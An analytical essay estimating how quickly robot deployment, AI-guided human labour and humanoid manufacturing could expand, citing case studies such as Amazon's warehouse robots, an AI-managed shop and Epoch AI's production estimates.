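Unlike driverless vehicle companies, Amazon did not need regulators to open roads to its warehouse robots. It bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had about 15,000 of its machines at work by the end of 2014. It passed a million robots of all kinds in the middle of 2025, which implies that the number doubled about every 21 months on average. This may be the best single record of how fast one determined buyer deploys machines that already work, though Amazon wanted only as many as its own warehouses could use.

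Most of these robots do a simple job. The original design is a flat machine that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a person, who takes out the item a customer has ordered. The floor is level, the robot uses markers to work out where it is, and people mostly stay out of its way. Workers no longer have to walk to the shelves, but people still do much of the picking, packing and loading, and technicians maintain the machines. Amazon's workforce grew more than tenfold over the same period, mainly because the company sold so much more.

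In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with METR's Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he expects this arrangement to be common for a long time. A simple, durable robot can often do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A humanoid that could fetch its own box would cost more and break more often, so the person is the cheaper solution for a company with one factory.

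Mining companies have used driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, a dozen years before Waymo opened to the public. The trucks weigh hundreds of tonnes and work outdoors in dust and heat, so field work doesn't in itself rule out automation. But a mining company can arrange its site almost like a factory by building the roads, keeping the public off them and tracking every other vehicle. Each truck also runs day and night, so removing the driver saves several people's wages in places where it is expensive to house them.

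Loading the trucks has been harder to automate than driving them, because an excavator has to deal with rock that lies differently after every scoop. Repair has hardly changed, and someone still has to be at the mine when a tyre or hydraulic hose fails. Lee argues more generally that the last 1% of the work needs a person on site. Since such sites are scattered all over the world, he thinks they would need many people in total even if each needed few.

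### Humanoids at work

Humanoids have done very little paid work so far. The most detailed public record is from Figure's trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where robots placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. By Figure's account, they ran for about 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year before holidays, so the trial amounted to about 60% of one person's working year. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other component.

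This was real production work, so it is better evidence of durability than a four-minute household demonstration. But it was a single repetitive task in a place arranged for it, and an ordinary industrial arm could probably have been set up to do it. A trial like this can show which joints wear out, though it gives little evidence of whether a humanoid could move around a factory doing whatever work was needed, which is the main reason to want one.

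Most other humanoids are not doing productive work. Innovation Post's *Umanoidi, dalla Cina il 90% dei robot prodotti* reports that manufacturers made more than 20,000 in 2025 and that only about 10% went into real applications. The rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. That would mean about 2,000 were at work worldwide, and the true number is probably lower, since "real applications" may well include trials like BMW's. In September 2026, *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) still described Chinese production as exceeding proven demand.

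Robots used for data collection earn nothing today, but their recordings help train better controllers, so buying them may be a sensible investment. Their owners are betting that a better controller is what humanoids still need, so high sales of these robots are little evidence of how useful humanoids are now.

### Delays that better AI would shorten

Several of the delays come from the limits of today's controllers. If Waymo's cars had handled construction sites as well as a competent human driver does, they would not have kept driving into closed lanes, and the company would probably still be offering freeway rides. Remote assistance exists because the software sometimes can't interpret a situation. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%; work on the remaining 1% took most of the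 decade.

Better AI should also reduce the engineering needed at each new site. For driverless vehicles, somebody has to turn sensor recordings into a map, choose depots, write the safety case and test the software against local roads. In a factory, engineers have to design fixtures, program movements and connect the robot to the other machines. Much of this work can be done remotely, so digital workers could do it even before they could control the robot well. A controller that learned a new task from a short demonstration would make some of this engineering unnecessary.

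Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor wears down after a week, so the owner has to send it back to the factory. A more intelligent controller might move the arm more gently, and digital engineers might design a better elbow, but someone would still have to run the new elbow for months to find out how long it lasts. Engineers can speed up such tests by running parts harder than normal, but they may miss faults that only appear with age.

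Safety approval depends partly on better AI and partly on miles driven. The quickest way for Waymo to regain the freeways is to show California that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is partly an AI problem. But Waymo also needs enough driving to demonstrate safety. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the 270 million miles in Waymo's safety analysis. That is barely enough to compare fatal crashes. At the 6 million miles a week that FutureSearch gives for late November, a completely new controller would need 45 weeks to cover the same distance. A larger fleet could do it sooner if regulators allowed the expansion before they had the evidence.

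Thin margins can keep a robot from spreading even when it has no serious technical problem. Around six years before their conversation, Lee watched Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee isn't sure why. He suspects the reasons are the cost of making them reliable and easy to repair, the labour of maintaining them, and the small profit on each delivery. Better AI could cut the cost of supervision, but it wouldn't make customers willing to pay much more for delivery.

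### How far the slow record can be trusted

Lee concludes from robotaxis and delivery robots that things in the physical world generally take longer than expected. He estimates that once a humanoid prototype can do everything a person can, it would take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is cognitive, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If an AI could run today's robot bodies, she thinks, many of them would already be built.

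The Waymo record supports Cotra on the years before about 2023. Cars, roads and passengers were already available, and the change was in how well the software drove. Once it was good enough for city streets, weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months. A projection from Waymo's growth in 2022 would have been badly wrong by 2026. Similarly, we can't infer much about demand for a robot that could do hundreds of tasks from the slow spread of robots that each need weeks of engineering to do one.

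Another reason for caution about the record is that companies put up with delay when the gain is small. If a robot saves a factory a fraction of one wage, the factory has little reason to rearrange the building or press the government for new rules. A robot that paid for itself in six weeks, as in Binder's estimate, would give owners, investors and perhaps governments a much stronger reason to deal with repairs and permits quickly. It would also give workers a stronger reason to resist, as taxi drivers have done.

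Lee still has the stronger argument about what happens once the controller works. Amazon had robots that worked, was the only owner, wanted the robots and could design its buildings around them, yet its fleet took about 21 months to double. Waymo's fleet has grown by half since February. These cases don't show the fastest growth possible, because Amazon was equipping only its own warehouses and Waymo's software still has faults. But both fleets grew far more slowly than an operator can copy an AI model.

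About 18,000 of the humanoid robots made in 2025 went to research, data collection and entertainment. Even if a perfect controller let all of them work around the clock at human speed without breaking down, they would put in only as many hours as about 76,000 people working 40-hour weeks, less than 0.1% of the full-time workforce of the United States.

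## People working under the direction of software

Only about 2,000 humanoid robots were doing real work in 2025, but billions of people can do physical work. Until factories have built far more robots, digital workers could get physical work done by telling people what to do. Someone who has never repaired a boiler could wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI names the parts and explains which screw to turn.

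In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise them. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many people on a complicated project. None of this needs new machinery, so it could spread before capable robots do. They call the piece a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

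### The tenfold estimate

The estimate multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from desk workers taking up manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and this range is part of the evidence for the gain from better workers. Pay doubles from the bottom of the range to the top, but a labourer in the middle would earn only about a third more by reaching the top. Some of the difference in pay also reflects location or seniority.

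Forethought also relies on studies of workers within the same firm, in which the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The very best here are workers three standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the best in 700 if output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Critics object that assuming a normal distribution ignores the possibility that a few workers are many times better than the rest. Others reply that measured output looks roughly normal in most jobs, and that very uneven distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work. The critics suspect that researchers mostly measure tasks in which nobody could be many times better.

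For manual work, the shape of the distribution of output across workers probably matters less than its width. If the standard deviation is 20% of average output, the best worker in 700 produces 1.6 times the average on a normal curve and about 1.8 times on a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail. Estimates of the width vary much more than this. In one study that Forethought cites, which measures performance in dollars, a worker three standard deviations up performs at 25 times the median.

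How much an AI's direction can help also depends on why the best workers are better. An AI can tell a mechanic which fault to check first, but it can't give a plasterer the skill that comes from practice or a roofer more stamina.

The estimate of a threefold gain from better-run organisations comes from comparing top firms with average ones. The underlying studies give a range of 1.7 to 3.7. Top firms lead partly because they have better equipment, which Forethought allows for by choosing a less extreme firm as its benchmark. They also have better staff, so combining this gain with the gain from better workers may count part of it twice. If better staff account for a factor of 1.3 within the threefold lead, the combined gain is 4.6-fold instead of sixfold.

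The last factor, a doubling of the manual workforce, looks too high even for the United States. If remote tasks take up 34% of working time, as Epoch AI's labels suggest, and everyone doing them switched to physical work, the amount of physical work would rise by about half. The rise would be smaller in poorer countries, which have fewer desk workers who could switch.

| Source of the gain | Forethought's factor | Lower factor | Basis for the lower factor |
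|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.3 | Moving from the middle to the top of US labourers' pay |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.7 | The lowest of the studies Forethought cites |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 | All remote work in the US giving way to physical work |
| Product | 12 | 3.3 | |

Multiplying the factors also assumes that machines and materials keep up. A road crew can't lay asphalt faster than its paving machine, however well an AI directs it. In Kording and Marinescu's model, a more than fivefold increase in physical workers sharing the same equipment only about doubled physical output. Better managers could loosen this limit by getting more from existing machines, for instance by running them at night. Even a 3.3-fold rise would equal 60 years of growth at 2% a year.

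### Novices in the laboratory

If AI can direct people well, it should help beginners do unfamiliar work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks such as measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of the time.

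Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

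There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a doubling or with no benefit. The estimate is also about whether beginners succeed, whereas Forethought's doubling is mainly about how much experienced workers produce.

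Participants with AI could ask it for advice, but it did not watch them work and step in. Two-fifths of them never sent it a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which newer models might get right.

### Guiding a hand with an ultrasound probe

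Heart ultrasound is closer to what Forethought has in mind. The operator has to hold a probe at the right place and angle on the patient's chest. Software can assess the quality of the resulting image and give the operator instructions for moving the probe.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a study in which eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber and to look for fluid around the heart. The review cautions that the study measured image quality, not whether anyone reached the right diagnosis.

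In a trial reported in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients each had one scan by an expert and one by a novice with AI guidance. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing who had done them, and their assessments of the expert and novice scans did not differ significantly. Of the clips that the software recorded automatically, 99.7% were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5% of those that novices recorded manually. The software presumably starts recording when it detects a good view, so the manual clips may come from the harder cases.

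These two studies had no group of unguided novices, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the guidance. Two other small experiments compared scans with and without AI help, using 14 novices and 10 trainee doctors with more experience. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, which tested a standard heart view, the help improved the experienced users' images but not the novices'. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit* reports no immediate improvement in a similar test on an abdominal view. The novices had only 20 minutes of teaching. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, cites randomised trials in which guidance did make novices faster or improve their images.

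People guided by software still benefit from practice. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* tested the method on 181 people in rural and remote communities, after training the operators with online material, a day in a laboratory and online mentoring. The operators obtained usable images for 72% of one set of heart views and 55% of another. The odds of a good scan nearly tripled from an operator's eleventh scan onwards, and doctors did better than other staff.

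Software seems able to teach a person a narrow manual skill within days if it can see the result of each movement. Repairs are harder to guide because they have many different steps and the important part may be out of sight. But people have an advantage over most robots when a part is hidden, because they can feel a plug click into place and tell the AI.

### An AI in charge of a shop

Forethought expects the largest gain to come from better management. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in real settings, is testing AI as a manager in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent and runs the shop to find out where agents fail, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

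Luna, an AI that runs a boutique in San Francisco, chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to bring in an employee at the last minute, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. People at Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits.

In August, Luna, the AI manager of a shop that had not made a profit, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs had to prompt it to look the policy up. People at the company carried out the dismissal.

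One shop without a comparison is weak evidence, and many new shops lose money under human managers too. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best current models. Still, its failures were in scheduling and keeping track of rules, which are basic parts of running any organisation. Binder likens watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

### Agents that hire people for errands

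An agent could also hire a different person for each job. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for errands such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. That figure doesn't show how many of those people have been paid, as Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out about an earlier count.

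On 20 February, the site reported 539,000 registered workers, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 public job listings, which had attracted almost 51,000 applications. Requesters had marked 37 of the listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. About a third of the listings had come through software channels, though a person may have been behind any of them. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.

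YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May. Accounts labelled as human had posted 676, and accounts labelled as agents or bots had posted 72, under only 20 names. About half of all listings required physical action, compared with three-quarters of those from agents or bots. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

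In October the founder said that people still posted most of the jobs, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). The article also mentions four registered workers whom no AI had hired, and a two-hour job that paid $70. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so it is a poor measure of paid errands.

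Many people are evidently willing to take instructions from software, at least for small jobs, but so far agents have had little work for them. These counts don't include agents that book a plumber or courier through an ordinary company, which may be a more practical way to get skilled work done.

### One task in twenty

People could also do the remaining tasks once machines do most physical work. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one.

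Suppose an economy has 100 workers, five of whom do a task that machines can't. If machines take over everything else and the other 95 people move to that task, it will have 20 times as many workers. It can then support 20 times as much output, provided machines expand the rest of production to match. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes firms can't reduce how much of the scarce task they need for each unit of output, whereas the growth models with a formal ceiling on output allow this.

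But the argument requires every displaced worker to move and to be as productive as the people already there. The table shows how much output could grow under weaker assumptions. Someone who moves but works at half the normal speed counts as half a worker.

| Share of work still needing people | All displaced workers move | Half | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, Binder's example | 20 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
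| 33%, the manual share of his core industries | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 66%, the share of US tasks Epoch AI labels as not remote | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The share of work that still needs humans matters as much as the number of people who move into it. Human labour could support a huge expansion if robots could do nearly everything, but only a modest one if they could do little more than they can today.

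The last 5% of work would probably include a lot of repair in cramped places and on old equipment, because such work is especially hard to automate. Much of it takes years to learn. If production doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. A trade with a four-year apprenticeship could keep up only by training 15 apprentices at a time for every qualified worker.

Few US jobs involve heavy lifting, but a 60-year-old accountant with bad knees would still struggle to work in a crawl space. Many displaced workers would also live far from the mines, substations and factories that needed them, often in another country.

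Higher wages would persuade some people to move or retrain. Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers at the start of a boom, and thinks more people might crowd into factories for a while. But care homes and restaurants would compete for the same people, and anyone with a good pension or large investments might prefer not to work.

AI guidance could shorten the training. A digital electrician might direct several helpers through their earpieces while one licensed person on site checked the connections. The ultrasound studies suggest that helpers could learn individual steps quickly, but Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason not to assume that beginners could soon manage a whole job. Where the law reserves the work for licensed people, legislators or regulators would also have to allow helpers to do it.

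## Production records and how fast robots could be built

Human workers could make up for a shortage of robots for a while, but an economy that kept growing would eventually need a very large number of robots. Production records show how many robots manufacturers make now and how quickly other industries have expanded when demand for their products suddenly jumped.

### How many humanoids manufacturers make

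Estimates of how many humanoid robots were made or sold in 2025 differ almost threefold. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, gave the lowest figure, about 7,000 sold, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The IFR excluded consumer and military robots but included legless machines that looked human and worked autonomously in places designed for people. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026). IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 18,000, including partly humanlike machines, according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026). Innovation Post's total of more than 20,000 is for robots made, not sold.

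The count of robots changes slightly depending on whether they are counted when finished, shipped or paid for. The Chinese company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. These figures differ by about 10%, so most of the disagreement between trackers must come from which machines they count and from gaps in what they know. Omdia put Unitree's shipments at 4,200, about a quarter below the company's own figure.

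WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 at 19,100, while Counterpoint Research (2026) puts them at more than 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry group announced over 40,000 from China alone, without explaining how the group had counted. That is more than the roughly 38,000 Counterpoint found worldwide in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025. Most of these robots still go to entertainment, research and data collection.

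Industrial robots, mostly arms, are a far bigger business, but one growing far more slowly. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now have 5 million in use. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, annual installations would take about ten years to double.

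### Output after a sudden rise in demand

Neither trend is much of a guide to what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work, because buyers would then want as many as they could get. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots a year the world could be making at the end of 2030 if demand surged in this way at the end of 2027. They assume that people run the expansion, without help from superintelligent AI or from robots that build robots.

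| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 after a surge in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, judging only by past surges |
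| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months. At that rate, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable because people already buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work.

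To estimate how a surge in demand affects output, they looked at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after demand rose.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
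| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of established products such as robot arms and drones would then double every 10 to 16 months. Robot arm production could reach roughly 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030.

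The estimate for humanoids is based on the assumption that growth in production slows to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, by the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 a year. The surge would raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at those rates, output would reach about 9 to 34 million a year, which is rounded to 10–30 million.

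The upper part of that range looks too high. None of the six industries grew 5.5-fold a year, not even rubber, which started from almost nothing. The method multiplies an already unusually fast growth rate by a ratio that comes mostly from slower industries. Humanoid output would reach 4.4 million a year if it grew as fast as US fighter production did, and 18 million if it grew as fast as US tank production. On the other hand, robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more to their buyers than any product in the table, so manufacturers might spend more to expand quickly, though they couldn't order whole industries to switch production as wartime governments could.

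### Building and staffing the factories

Denain and Rivière made a second estimate by asking what manufacturers would need. This gave the lower range of 1.5–3 million humanoids, with 5–10 million if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. The two estimates differ mainly because the second includes delays. If demand surges at the end of 2027, manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full production before the end of 2030.

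Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. With unlimited money, a robot factory in China might take six to nine months, though 10 to 12 months is more common. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there is faster. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles.

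The factories would not need an extraordinary amount of space. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, designed its 70,000-square-foot factory, RoboFab, to make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could make only 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that about 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

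This calculation depends on a target that Agility has not come near, since RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The staffing estimate also seems low, because it comes from battery and car plants. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at that density 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers. A country with a large car industry could probably still find that many, since most of the jobs don't require advanced skills. Parts suppliers would also need more factories and workers.

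### Motors, gears and screws

Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). A typical actuator contains an electric motor and a reducer, a set of gears that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Some joints use a precision screw instead, to convert the motor's rotation into a straight push.

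Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number of that part in a fairly simple humanoid. The results are upper limits because they assume that robot makers buy the entire supply.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that bear weight | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1 million |
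| Torque sensors, which measure turning force | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries come from such large industries that even a hundredfold rise in robot production would not strain them. Reducers are the scarcest part. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six.

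Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than computer chips, because they need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a clean room. A few Japanese firms have long dominated the business. Interesting Engineering cites estimates that Harmonic Drive Systems has 80 to 85% of the market for strain wave reducers and that Nabtesco supplies about 60% of the reducers for larger joints. Leaderdrive, a Chinese competitor, has reached about 10% of the strain wave market within a few years and is investing in capacity for another million reducers a year, enough for about 83,000 humanoids at 12 per robot.

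Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. Quadrupled output would equip 2 million humanoids a year if robot makers could buy all of it, so reaching even the range they call clearly achievable may take more reducers than are now planned. They think output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million robots a year.

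These numbers are for a humanoid with fairly simple hands, whereas the hands of Tesla's Optimus have dozens of small actuators. If most manufacturers chose hands like those of Optimus, each robot could need three times as many reducers, so the same supply would equip a third as many robots. The tiny reducers for fingers also differ from those that existing suppliers make in bulk. Manufacturers could therefore make more robots sooner if they used simple grippers, which have already done surprisingly delicate work in laboratory tests.

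### Magnets and trade restrictions

Powerful, compact motors use magnets that contain rare-earth metals. Who controls the supply matters more than its total quantity. Interesting Engineering cites estimates that China has 69% of rare-earth mining and about 90% of the world's capacity for processing magnets. China also has about 77% of battery manufacturing capacity.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that month that the restrictions were affecting the company's Optimus robot. Such controls would slow production much more outside China than inside it, where robot makers can often find suppliers of reducers, motors and batteries within a few hundred kilometres of one another.

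US restrictions on imports of Chinese robots would leave American buyers dependent on very small domestic producers. Fortune (2026) reports Omdia's estimate that Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025. An industry that makes 500 robots a year has to double its output almost seven times to reach 50,000, which takes five and a half years at ten months per doubling. Converting a large car plant could shorten this considerably, but only if the plant could get parts. Restrictions on parts would make that harder, so the two countries together would probably expand production more slowly than if they traded freely.

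### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He suggests that converted car factories could reach about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms at 1,500 kilograms each. If the converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million a year.

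Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is in large metal parts that machines can stamp or cast quickly, while a humanoid has a motor and a reducer at almost every joint. An estimate based on floor area is very different. If a factory can make 0.09 humanoids or 0.1 cars per square foot a year, converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million humanoids a year, and converting half would yield 40 million. These figures could be too low, because the output per square foot comes from one young factory and a robot takes up less room than a car.

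Building a billion humanoids a year would also require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Reaching that output would take about five years if production grew as fast as wartime synthetic rubber did, and more than seven at the rate of wartime fighter planes. Batteries would be less of a problem. Todd puts the power use of Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, so running for five hours on a charge would take a 1.5 kilowatt-hour battery. A billion of these would use three-quarters of the world's current battery output.

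The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the Second World War was the right comparison for an expansion run by people. He guessed that production might grow tenfold a year and agreed that it could go from 10,000 robots to a billion in about five years. But by his own rough estimate, wartime production of combat aircraft grew tenfold within one or two years and then only about doubled each year. Robot production that started at 10,000 and followed that pattern would reach about 0.8 to 1.6 million a year after five years. Todd replied that even the wartime economy had not kept up tenfold growth for five years.

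US carmakers switched to military production very quickly after the government banned civilian car production in February 1942, but the government was also paying for the weapons. Today's carmakers would still have customers for cars, and car prices would rise as some plants converted to building robots. Some of the most famous wartime production also took place in new factories, such as Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which took years to reach full output.

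Converted car plants could plausibly produce tens of millions of humanoids a year, given enough reducers. Reaching a billion a year within five years would require nearly everything to go right at once. Todd calls his figures order-of-magnitude estimates, and says that without car factories the expansion would probably take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles annually. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the historical record, and Kokotajlo thought production could reach a billion a year in about one year, but no comparable case supports either guess.

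### How costs fall as production grows

Todd expects robots to become much cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The cost of solar power fell by about 20% each time total production doubled, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. He starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000. At 20% per doubling, a thousandfold rise in production, or ten doublings, would cut the cost to about $10,000. At 5% the robot would still cost $60,000, and at 40% it would cost $600, which is less than the materials are likely to cost.

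The falling price of quadruped robots is somewhat encouraging. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and that the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. These machines are simpler and probably less durable, so the cost of making the same robot has fallen less than the price.

Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working continuously for three years, or about 26,000 hours, costs about $0.40 an hour, and roughly twice that with maintenance. Figure's robots ran for only about 1,250 hours in their trial at BMW, but even a robot that wore out after that long would cost only $8 an hour. Poor durability would therefore reduce demand in rich countries less than it would increase the number of robots that factories had to make, because owners would have to keep replacing them.

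### Tesla's targets and output

Tesla has the most ambitious plans of any humanoid maker. Musk predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, but the company did not start production on its new line until October 2026. The line is in the part of its Fremont, California, factory that used to make the Model S and Model X. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has not announced a price or said how many robots it has made.

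Musk now wants to build 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is about a million a year, the intended capacity of the Fremont line. It is five times as many as Denain and Rivière expect the whole world to be making then, and twice as many as today's supply of planetary reducers could equip. Tesla plans a second factory in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million a year.

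Musk's remarks suggest that the target is unlikely to be met on time. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and he expects production to increase slowly because the scarcest part will limit it (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla says the hands remain the most difficult part of the hardware. It doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027, and the first 10,000 to 20,000 are for a training programme in which they practise tasks repeatedly.

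Musk has also said that there is "no existing supply chain" for Optimus. Binder expects humanoids to become cheap because their parts resemble a car's. Both are partly right, because Tesla can buy cameras, battery cells and wiring from industries that already supply carmakers but has to develop much of the hand itself.

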